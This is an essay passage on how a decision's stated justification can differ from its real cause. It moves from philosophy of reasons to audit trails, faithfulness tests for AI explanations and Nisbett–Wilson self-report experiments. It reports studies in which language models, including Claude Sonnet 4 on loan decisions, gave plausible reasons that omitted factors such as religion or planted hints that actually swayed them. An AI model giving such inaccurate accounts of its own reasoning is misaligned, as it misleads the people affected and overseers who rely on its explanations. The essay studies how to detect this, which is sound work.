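# Explanation versus transparency: why a justification may not show how a decision was made

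## What it is to justify, explain and record a decision

A justification of a decision consists of considerations that count in its favour, while a causal explanation is an account of what produced it. One statement often provides both. A referee who says that the striker was offside gives a good ground for blowing the whistle and, usually, what caused him to blow it, so most people rarely need to distinguish the two. But a decision-maker can also offer reasons that are true and relevant yet have little to do with how the decision came about. Philosophers have long argued over this gap in human action, and it also matters to anyone subject to a ruling by a court, a government agency or a computer program.

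In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and a computer model scores her application by adding and subtracting points. (Real models are seldom this simple.) The pass mark is 600, and she starts with 635. The model takes off 15 points because her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes on debt repayments, is 45 per cent. It takes off another 40 because of her postcode. That leaves 580, so the bank refuses the loan. In its letter, the bank gives one reason, which is that her debt ratio is too high.

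Her debt ratio is high, and under the bank's lending rules a ratio like hers counts against an applicant. A cautious loan officer who had never heard of the model might have refused her for it. But the bank refused her because of her postcode. With the same debts and a postcode that didn't lower her score, she would have scored 620 and got the loan. With hardly any debt and the same postcode, she would have scored 595, and the bank would still have refused her.

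When she rings the bank to ask why, she might be asking whether refusal was the right decision, and her debt ratio has some bearing on that. She might be asking what produced the refusal, which was mostly her postcode. Or she might want to know how anybody could tell, which depends on what record of the scoring exists and who can look at it. The bank can answer one of these questions well without answering the others. Its letter gave a stated reason, meaning whatever a decision-maker, or someone speaking for it, offers to a person who asks why. The term leaves open whether the reason supports the decision, caused it, or did neither.

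### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers of action draw this distinction by separating normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A motivating reason is one that the person acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in August 2024, gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still count just as much in favour of the tax, but it would not be why she introduced it.

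A gap of this sort can be innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells Julia Markovits's example of Captain Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus without engine thrust and without losing a life. The lives at stake were an excellent reason for what he did, but he said afterwards that he hadn't been thinking about them, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him.

A single normative reason does not settle what someone ought to do, because other reasons may outweigh it. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. Similarly, the applicant's debt ratio is a reason to refuse her, but a steady job or a long history of paying on time might count for more, so the bank could be wrong to refuse her even if it is right about the ratio.

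Explanatory reasons explain an act, whether or not they favour it or guided the person who did it. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. She is innocent, so there is no normative reason to kill her, leaving aside whether infidelity could ever be one. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and he would give it as his reason if asked, but his belief that she is unfaithful explains the killing. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, gives the example of Arthur, who shouts at a traffic warden because he is angry. His anger explains the shouting but isn't his reason for it, because he doesn't see it as counting in favour of shouting.

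The postcode explains the refusal, just as Arthur's anger explains his action. A motivating reason is something that seems, to whoever is acting, to favour the act. A scoring model probably has no motivating reasons, because nothing can seem favourable to a sum of points. With a machine, then, the likely confusion is between what favours the result and what explains it.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks it is a mistake to treat these as different sorts of thing. In a passage from his book *Practical Reality* (2000), quoted at length in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, he writes of "just two questions that we use the single notion of a reason to answer". The questions are whether a reason is a good one and whether it moved the person. The same fact may answer both, as it does for the honest Chancellor. (Othello's case suggests a further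 question, about what explains the act.) With the bank's letter, one has to ask which question the bank is using the debt ratio of 45 per cent to answer, and there is little point in asking what kind of reason the ratio is.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can have a reason for an action without acting on that reason. The American philosopher Donald Davidson examined what makes a reason the one a person acted on in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (such as a want, a sense of duty or a passing urge) and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief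 together the "primary reason" for the action, and he claims that it causes the action.

Davidson argues that citing an agent's attitude and belief shows why the action looked reasonable to the agent, but doesn't fully explain it. A person can have a reason and act in line with it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson borrows an example from another philosopher, A. I. Melden, about a driver approaching a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, and he raises his arm. He had a reason to signal, but he might have raised his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson proposes that when we say someone acted because of a reason, the "because" is one of ordinary cause and effect. He adds that anyone who thinks reasons explain actions in some other way must say what that way is.

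When Davidson argued that reasons are causes, he was opposing the consensus of the day, and his footnotes list Gilbert Ryle, Elizabeth Anscombe, Stuart Hampshire and Melden among his opponents. Most philosophers now agree with him, and Kietzmann (2022) describes his view, causalism, as the dominant one. Some still reject it, including Dancy. *Reasons and Causes*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2013 essay collection, describes two others: Julia Tanney, who denies that reasons are mental items that trigger actions, and Scott Sehon, who thinks that reasons explain an action by its goal rather than its cause. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* defends causalism but concedes that Sehon and others have met Davidson's challenge. Capraru argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons played no part in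 producing their actions.

Giuseppina D'Oro argues against causalism in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*. Her example is a trip to a conference on a theme close to her heart, held in Dublin, a city she had always wanted to visit. When she came home, her partner asked whether she'd had a nice holiday. D'Oro takes him to be looking for the reason that makes most sense of her going, given all he knows about her, and she thinks he can find it without appealing to causes. He can ask, for instance, whether she would have gone if the conference had been in Sheffield. The causalist in the dialogue replies that two reasons will sometimes fit equally well, and that there is still a fact about which of them moved her, even if nobody ever discovers it. D'Oro accepts that there will be ties but denies that appealing to causes is a legitimate way to break them, just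 as a game of football couldn't decide a tennis set.

The causalist seems to have the stronger argument on ties, since the partner presumably wants to know something about her, beyond which story is coherent. But little in the loan case depends on who is right. D'Oro accepts that people make up flattering reasons after the event, so she has to distinguish those from the real ones as much as Davidson does, and nobody doubts that a computed score has causes. Davidson's argument concerns what makes a stated reason the real one, and leaves open how to find out whether it is. The usual test, as in the Sheffield question, is to change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the decision changes.

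### The same gap in belief and in science

A person can have excellent grounds for believing something but believe it for other reasons. Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it the basing relation. Most of them think that a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason, and that merely having the reason isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a much-disputed example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everybody believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes that his client is innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument which shows that the cards were right. He can see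 that the argument works, but the crimes are so grisly, and he wants so badly for the killer to be caught, that only his faith in the cards can convince him.

Lehrer thinks that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, although it doesn't cause his belief. Alvin Goldman is unconvinced. He holds that the lawyer doesn't know his client is innocent if he believes this only because of the cards. The bank is in much the same position, because its file contains a respectable ground for refusal but something else led it to refuse.

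Marshall Swain tried to defend Lehrer's verdict by weakening the required link between a reason and a belief. Roughly, a reason is a basis for a belief if it causes the belief, or would have caused it had the actual cause been absent. The applicant could ask the bank whether her debt ratio passes this test. Without the postcode penalty, she would have scored 620, so the debt ratio would not have led to a refusal. The bank's stated reason therefore lacks even Swain's weaker link to its decision.

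Something can cause a belief without being its basis. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, getting rattled, dropping a cup of tea and scalding his leg. Seeing her is part of what causes his belief that his leg hurts, but not part of his grounds for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain and have several rival proposals for ruling such chains out. Similarly, a clerk's typing error might cause a bank to refuse a loan without being anyone's ground for refusing it.

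In science, the gap between how a result is found and how it is justified is open and mostly harmless. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that actual thinking is vague, fluctuates and skips steps. He held that a theory of knowledge should instead deal with a "rational reconstruction", the thinking as it ought to go if every step is to be sound. A mathematician's published proof comes close to this, and it may look nothing like the way she found the result. Reichenbach named the two sides the context of discovery and the context of justification. In a passage quoted in *The Fall of Reichenbach*, he leaves discovery to psychology and reserves justification for the logic of science.

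Nobody accuses the mathematician of hiding anything, because her readers can check the proof line by line, and how she found it doesn't affect whether it holds. The loan applicant can check that her ratio is high, but the letter doesn't let her check whether a ratio of 45 per cent is enough for a refusal at this bank. It isn't, since someone with the same debts and a better postcode gets the loan.

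### Transparency and audit trails

Transparency is the openness of a decision process to inspection. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) contrasts it with post-hoc interpretation, which means working out afterwards how a model behaved and why. Transparency concerns how the model works internally, and an inspector can examine the whole model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it. The paper uses a definition from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which any of these is transparent only if a person can comprehend its functioning in its entirety. That standard is demanding, and it combines openness with understanding. The two are better kept separate, because a person can inspect a fully open process and still not understand it.

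Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell a story in which a bank discloses a whole calculation without explaining its result. The bank turns down Lucie's mortgage because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. It shows her a diagram of the neural network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. It also shows her the data on her case, a list of some 100,000 whole numbers, and lets her watch the system calculate her score layer by layer. She points to a number halfway through, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank insists that the number means nothing by itself. Lucie has seen every step, but the bank still can't tell her whether the problem was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

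Most people hear about a decision after it is made, so they have to rely on whatever records someone kept to learn how it was made. An audit trail is a record that the decision-maker creates while deciding, which another party can use to check or replay the steps.

The record has to be made at the time of the decision. A bank that works out in June what its model must have done in March is producing a post-hoc explanation, which may well be right but lets the bank choose the reason that sounds best. The record also has to be complete enough to replay the decision. For the loan, it has to include the application as the model received it, the version of the model in use that day, the points for each item and the pass mark. If the bank has since updated its model without having recorded the earlier version, the same application might now score 612, and nobody could reconstruct the 580. Someone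 outside the bank also has to be able to check the record. If only the bank's staff can read the log, or if they can edit it without anyone noticing, outsiders have to trust the bank's account.

An audit trail like this would record that 40 points were deducted for the postcode. Whether a postcode should lower anybody's score by that much is a question of justification, which logging can't answer. The trail also needn't be public. If the bank showed it only to a regulator, the regulator could still replay the decision, but the applicant would hardly call the process transparent.

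### Match, omission and fabrication

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the decision. It is plausible if it sounds convincing to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. The bank's letter is plausible because people know that banks turn applicants down for having too much debt. Whether it is faithful depends on how many points each factor took off the applicant's score. If the debt ratio had taken off 40 points and the postcode none, the stated reason would match the cause. On the original figures, the letter is a case of omission, because the ratio did take off 15 points but the bank has left out the postcode, which took her below the line. If the ratio had taken off nothing and the postcode 40, the letter would be a fabrication, because it would name a factor that played no part, and it would also leave out the real cause. The applicant receives the same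 letter in all three cases, and her ratio is equally high in each, so she cannot tell from the letter which case is hers.

Some omission is unavoidable. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, everyday explanations don't attempt to give the whole causal chain behind an event. The bank doesn't need to mention that the applicant filled in a form, but it is at fault for leaving out the postcode, because the postcode decided the outcome.

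Checking whether a stated reason is true doesn't show whether it was the actual reason for the decision. Othello's stated reason, that Desdemona was unfaithful, is false, but it accurately reports what moved him. The bank's stated reason is true but doesn't accurately report what led to its decision. In Alvarez's milder example of Othello's mistake, she gives her cousin money for his rent and then learns that he only wanted a plasma television. She was wrong that he was in need, but that belief was still her reason for giving him the money.

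An unfaithful account can be sincere. In another of Alvarez's examples, Albert says that he went to the library to borrow a book, when in fact he went because Helen was there and he has a crush on her. He may be hiding his real reason, or he may have deceived himself about it. Something similar could happen at the bank. The employee who writes the letter may never have seen the points. She might open the file, notice a debt ratio of 45 per cent, remember that the bank dislikes high ratios, and write down what she sincerely believes was the reason.

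## How to test whether a stated reason was a cause

The loan applicant can't tell from her letter what caused the refusal, and a longer or better-argued letter might not help. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models approve or reject invented loan applications and give their reasoning. One model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, received two versions of the same application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for rejecting one version was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, but it approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion as a reason. Each decision looks sensible on its own, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

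*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) rules out human opinions of an explanation as a test of its faithfulness, because people who rate an explanation are rating how plausible they find it. Using expert raters wouldn't solve this problem, since anyone who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. The paper also rules out marking explanations against the correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do.

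### Changing one factor

An experimenter can first test what affects the decision without relying on the explanation. She picks one factor, such as the postcode, varies it at random while keeping everything else the same, and measures how much the decisions change. She varies it at random because people in some postcodes may also have lower incomes, and a simple comparison of real applicants would mix up the effects of postcode and income. She then checks whether the stated reasons mention the factor.

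The procedure is much the same for people and machines, except that people may remember the first version of a case when they see the second. A loan officer who has refused a file will probably recognise it later the same day with a new postcode, so experimenters often show the two versions to different people and compare the groups' decisions. A computer program that starts afresh each time can be tested on both versions.

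Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, applied this counterfactual test to explanations that models write in ordinary sentences. In one case, a model compared the phrase "A tall person in a suit" with a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered that the description neither implied nor contradicted the phrase. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model reasonably switched its answer to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour. For up to 59 per cent of the questions in one set, the researchers found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation. Because they tried a range of insertions on each question, this figure measures how often a search can find an unfaithful explanation, not how often explanations are unfaithful.

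In symbols, let D be the factor, with D = 1 for the applicant's real postcode and D = 0 for one that carries no penalty. Y(1) and Y(0) are the decisions on the same file in the two cases, and Z is the explanation that comes with Y(1). There are four possible results:

| | Z names D | Z doesn't name D |
|---|---|---|
| Changing D changes Y | Disclosure | Omission |
| Changing D doesn't change Y | Fabrication | Correct silence |

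The two error rates are then:

- Omission rate = P(Z doesn't name D, given that Y(1) ≠ Y(0))
- Fabrication rate = P(Z names D, given that Y(1) = Y(0))

The disclosure rate is one minus the omission rate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation and illustrates it with the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation shouldn't present the secrecy as a reason for it.

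An auditor needs both rates, because a model could reduce its omission rate to zero by copying out the whole application as its explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its explanations left out an influential word 24 per cent of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 29 per cent of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But on the common-sense questions, the explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they named words that had made no difference almost as often as influential ones. The correlation between how much a word shifted the model's prediction and whether the explanation named it was 0.08 on the common-sense questions and 0.41 on the sentence task. The common-sense explanations therefore gave a reader almost no information about which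 words mattered, despite their lower omission rate.

The tester also has to decide what counts as naming a factor. A keyword search would count "your postcode played no part in this decision" as a disclosure because it contains the word "postcode", even though the sentence is a denial. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied two automated methods to the same 10,276 answers, all of which a planted hint had changed. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of answers according to one method and 82.6 per cent according to the other. Two published disclosure rates can therefore differ by several percentage points even if the models do not differ.

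### Allowing for chance

Suppose a second bank uses a language model to decide its applications and write its letters. Unlike the first bank's points model, the language model doesn't always reach the same decision on the same file. An auditor takes 200 applications that the model has refused, changes the postcode on each, and runs them again. Sixty of the refusals become approvals. The postcode appears as a reason in 15 of the 60 original refusal letters, so the raw disclosure rate is 25 per cent.

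Some of those 60 decisions might have flipped anyway. To estimate how many, the auditor changes something in the original 200 files that ought to be irrelevant, such as the reference number, and 10 refusals turn into approvals. If chance flips the same number of decisions in both experiments, about 10 of the 60 flips had nothing to do with the postcode. There was no reason for the letters in those 10 cases to mention it. If none of them did, all 15 disclosures belong to the other 50 cases, and the corrected rate is 15/(60 − 10), or 30 per cent.

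The correction depends heavily on that last assumption. If a share m of the letters in the chance cases named the postcode, the corrected rate is (15 − 10m)/50. If m is 25 per cent, the rate stays at 25 per cent. If all 10 letters named the postcode, it falls to 10 per cent. The auditor can roughly estimate m by reading the original letters for the files that flipped when only the reference number changed. She also assumes that the model ignores reference numbers, and that chance flips don't fall on files that the new postcode would have flipped anyway. If some do, she should subtract fewer than 10.

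She should then look at the 140 files where the new postcode made no difference. If 35 of the letters in those files also mention the postcode, the rate is again 25 per cent, so a mention is no evidence that the postcode affected the decision. If only 7 do, the rate is 5 per cent and a mention is some evidence, even though most of the applicants whom the postcode affected are not told about it.

A single pair of runs, one with a hint and one without, can't show whether the hint changed the answer or the answer changed by chance. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice problem that a model got wrong unaided and right with a hint. Its working looked flawless and never mentioned the hint. The hint may have made the difference, but a model whose answers vary from run to run might also have got the problem right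 on a second try without help. The obvious remedy is to run each version several times.

An easier remedy is to switch off the randomness. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, but Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, set theirs to choose the most likely word every time. This makes repeated runs agree more closely, but a model can still react to trivial changes in its input. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's output, so an auditor still needs an irrelevant edit for comparison.

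Chance also tends to flip decisions in both directions, whereas a real influence usually flips more of them one way. In their loan experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore compare the number of flips in each direction using McNemar's test, a standard statistical test. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the answers where the decision flipped. The 12.4 per cent figure is less secure than the 3.7-point difference because, like the auditor's raw 25 per cent, it covers all the flipped decisions, including any that flipped by chance.

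### What the test misses

The test gives an odd result for the first bank's points model. Changing the applicant's debt ratio alone wouldn't have saved her from refusal, so a letter that names it counts as a fabrication, even though the ratio did lower her score. This happens because the test only counts edits that change the decision. Siegel and colleagues criticised this kind of test in 2024 because it counts an edit that moves the probability of an answer from 49 to 51 per cent, but not one that moves it from 1 to 49. They measure the whole shift in probabilities instead. By a graded measure of this kind, the debt ratio had a small influence and the postcode a larger one, so the letter counts as an omission.

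A worse case is when two causes are each enough on their own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the bank refused everyone with a debt ratio above 40 per cent and also everyone in certain postcodes, and an applicant failed on both counts. Changing either one leaves her refused, so by this test, neither caused the refusal. Mueller (2024) discusses the problem for experiments on the inner parts of neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, using a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would still have shattered if either had held back.

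Changing both factors together would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly, to more than a million with 20 factors. Mueller also suggests adding causes instead of only removing them. The auditor could take a file with low debts and a good postcode, change only the postcode to a bad one, and see whether the bank refuses it. A refusal would show that a bad postcode is enough to cause one, but not that it caused the original refusal. If the bank checks postcodes first and stops as soon as an applicant fails, the postcode alone caused that refusal and the bank never looked at the debts. The auditor would need a record of the steps to know that.

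When each person sees only one version, an experiment can show that something affected the group without showing which people it affected. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve 40 of 100 applications with one postcode and 60 of 100 similar ones with another. The better postcode may have helped 20 of every 100 applicants and made no difference to the rest, but the totals would be the same if it had helped 60 and harmed 40. An officer who says the postcode didn't influence her may well be right about her own decisions. Similarly, a shopper choosing among identical pairs of stockings may be right that their position didn't sway her, even if it swayed shoppers in general.

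An edit can also produce a file that no real applicant would submit. A postcode from the most expensive street in town looks strange next to a very low rent, and a model might react to the mismatch instead of the postcode. Arcuschin and colleagues used software that sometimes wrote unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. Their filter for edits with unintended changes removed 42 per cent of the factors they had planned to test, and they accept that some bad edits probably got through. In their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs and kept only the most natural-sounding 5 per cent, because many of the top 20 per cent still read very oddly. Even a natural edit might work indirectly. Atanasova and colleagues note that a new word could draw a model's attention to another part of the text, which then decides the answer. They still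 expect the explanation to mention the new word, because inserting it changed the answer.

Every explanation leaves something out, so omitting a factor doesn't necessarily make an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this point to defend chains of thought, the text a language model writes to work towards an answer before giving it. If this text is a compressed account of the process, leaving out a planted cue may show only that the account is incomplete. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* asks why anyone should hold language models to a stricter standard than people. But lack of space is a poor excuse when an explanation omits the deciding factor and includes factors that made no difference.

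Asking for more detail can test whether an explanation left out a cause for brevity. Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked for explanations at several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and tracked how often each named words that had changed the answer and words that hadn't. If an influential factor appears only in the longer versions, brevity is a reasonable explanation for its absence from the short ones, provided that the longer versions don't name everything. If it never appears, there are still two possibilities, which Eftekharizadeh (2026) explains in *What Would Falsify It?*. The process that wrote the explanation may have had no contact with the real cause, or it may have used the cause without naming it, and the text would look the same either way.

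### Predicting new decisions

A second group of tests measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the decision-maker will do next. In a version called forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and predict the model's decision. Researchers can also give them new inputs, and some have used this method to measure the value of language models' explanations of their own answers. This might be the more useful test for the loan applicant, since she presumably wants to know what would happen if she applied again.

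Jacovi and Goldberg trace forward simulation to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They found this assumption and two others behind the tests researchers were using in 2020, but they endorse none of the three. This one could fail when a false reason still predicts most decisions. Suppose a bank refuses people purely because of their postcode, but sends them all a letter saying that it refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40 per cent. Of the next 100 applicants, 40 live in the wrong postcodes, and 38 of those have debt ratios above the stated limit. Only 3 of the other 60 do. An observer who believes the letter will predict 95 of the 100 decisions correctly. Without the letter, her best guess would be that everyone gets a loan, which would be right 60 times.

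The letter's explanation predicts the bank's decisions very well, but it is wrong about how the bank made them. If the 38 refused applicants with high debt ratios paid off their debts and applied again, the observer would expect them all to get loans, but the bank would refuse every one. The letter predicted the decisions only because debt and postcode were correlated among the bank's usual customers. A prediction test can catch this error if it includes applicants who don't fit that pattern. The surest way to get such cases is to change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

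Atanasova and colleagues' second test builds a new input from only the stated reasons and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. The bank that rejects applicants for their postcode but cites their debt ratio would approve an otherwise sound application with a high debt ratio, so its letter would fail the test. On a task that involved spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, up to 40 per cent of the explanations they tested failed.

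Usefulness is an even weaker test than prediction of whether a stated reason was a cause. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their work, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

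One of the other two assumptions is that a model decides similar cases similarly if and only if it reasons about them similarly. But the arithmetic is almost identical for applicants who score 599 and 601, and only one of them gets a loan. The remaining assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This holds for the points model, where a postcode lowers the score by 40 points whatever the applicant's debts, but not for a bank that refuses anyone who fails either of two checks. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for language models, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question, and partly because its answer may come from what it learned in training instead of from the input.

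Parcalabescu and Frank raise a broader objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that many of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, since the reasoning behind them is usually unknown. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a model works inside, but less to an applicant who wants to know whether she was refused a loan because of her postcode, since a well-controlled change of postcode can show that without anyone examining the model's internals.

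Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the process it describes to be wrong on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, because they think it is unproductive to keep proving that methods aren't perfectly faithful. For example, an explanation of the points model that mentioned only the postcode would be accurate enough for someone who scored 595 because of it, but would mislead an applicant who had also lost 40 points for her debts.

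## How well people know the causes of their own choices

Psychologists can check a person's explanation of her own choice with the same counterfactual test that an auditor uses on a bank's explanation for refusing an application. She made the choice herself, so she seems better placed to explain it than the employee who writes the bank's refusal letter, who may never have seen how the model scored the application. Even so, psychologists have argued over the results of these tests for almost fifty years.

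### Stockings, detergent and two cords

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment, in which shoppers judged the quality of clothes in what looked like a consumer survey. Nisbett and Wilson had tried to influence the answers by changing how the clothes smelled. That didn't work, but they noticed that the position of the clothes made a difference. In one version, 52 people said which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson aren't sure why position had this effect, but they suggest that people were shopping around and passed over the first pairs in case something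 better came along.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight prompts raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

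Some of these students were probably right. If 10 per cent give an answer without the prompt and 20 per cent give it with the prompt, about half of the prompted students who gave it would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by subtracting the unprompted rate from the prompted rate to estimate how many students each prompt had influenced. They also asked the students directly whether the word pairs had affected them, and about a third said that they probably had. For each prompt, they then divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some prompts, no students reported an influence even though the estimate was that several had been affected, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the estimate allowed.

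People also said they were influenced by things that had made no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers found the extract equally moving with or without it, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had added to the impact. In another study, 55 per cent of students who watched a film while a power saw was running outside said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had not detectably lowered any of them. Most students who watched the film out of focus said, correctly, that the poor focus hadn't affected their ratings.

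Much of the paper reviews older experiments. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people couldn't find it. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

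Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's subjects mentioned the moving cord. But he had first shown some people a decoy hint by twirling a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials didn't help. Everyone who saw both hints credited the decoy and denied that the moving cord had helped. A weight on a cord looks more like the source of the idea than a cord that happens to move, so even the people who named the right hint may have been guessing.

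Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more bystanders. Latané and Darley asked their subjects subtly, bluntly and in every other way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the subjects kept saying no.

### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain a choice, they mostly judge what would plausibly cause a choice like that, using ideas they share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be giving the usual reason people enjoy parties. He only needs to check his memory to confirm that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

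If they are right, an outsider who has only read a description of the situation should do just as well. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how each factor would influence the ratings.

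For the intelligence rating, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the factors' real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better. The two groups gave similar answers whether or not they were accurate, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

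John Adair and Barry Spinner object, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), that this use of outsiders confounds the test. On the intelligence rating, for example, a reader could have known what had swayed her even though an outsider guessed it correctly. The other ratings are better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson, because readers and outsiders made the same mistakes, which would be an odd coincidence if the readers had been consulting their own minds. But each of these correlations covers only five factors and compares averages for whole groups, which would not show it if one woman cared a great deal about the spilled coffee and knew that she did.

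Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They say their attempt to pick such situations failed, because their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect had one. This makes it harder to accuse them of rigging the results. Still, a few hand-picked situations can show that people are sometimes badly wrong about themselves, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary life.

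They also concede that a choice can have several causes, so a shopper who named something other than position might have been right that it mattered more than position did. Some people may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner raise a related concern, that subjects feel pressure to say what an experimenter seems to want. They conclude that the data don't hold up under an analysis of these pressures, and that the review of earlier research was selective.

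### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that can show when an individual is wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

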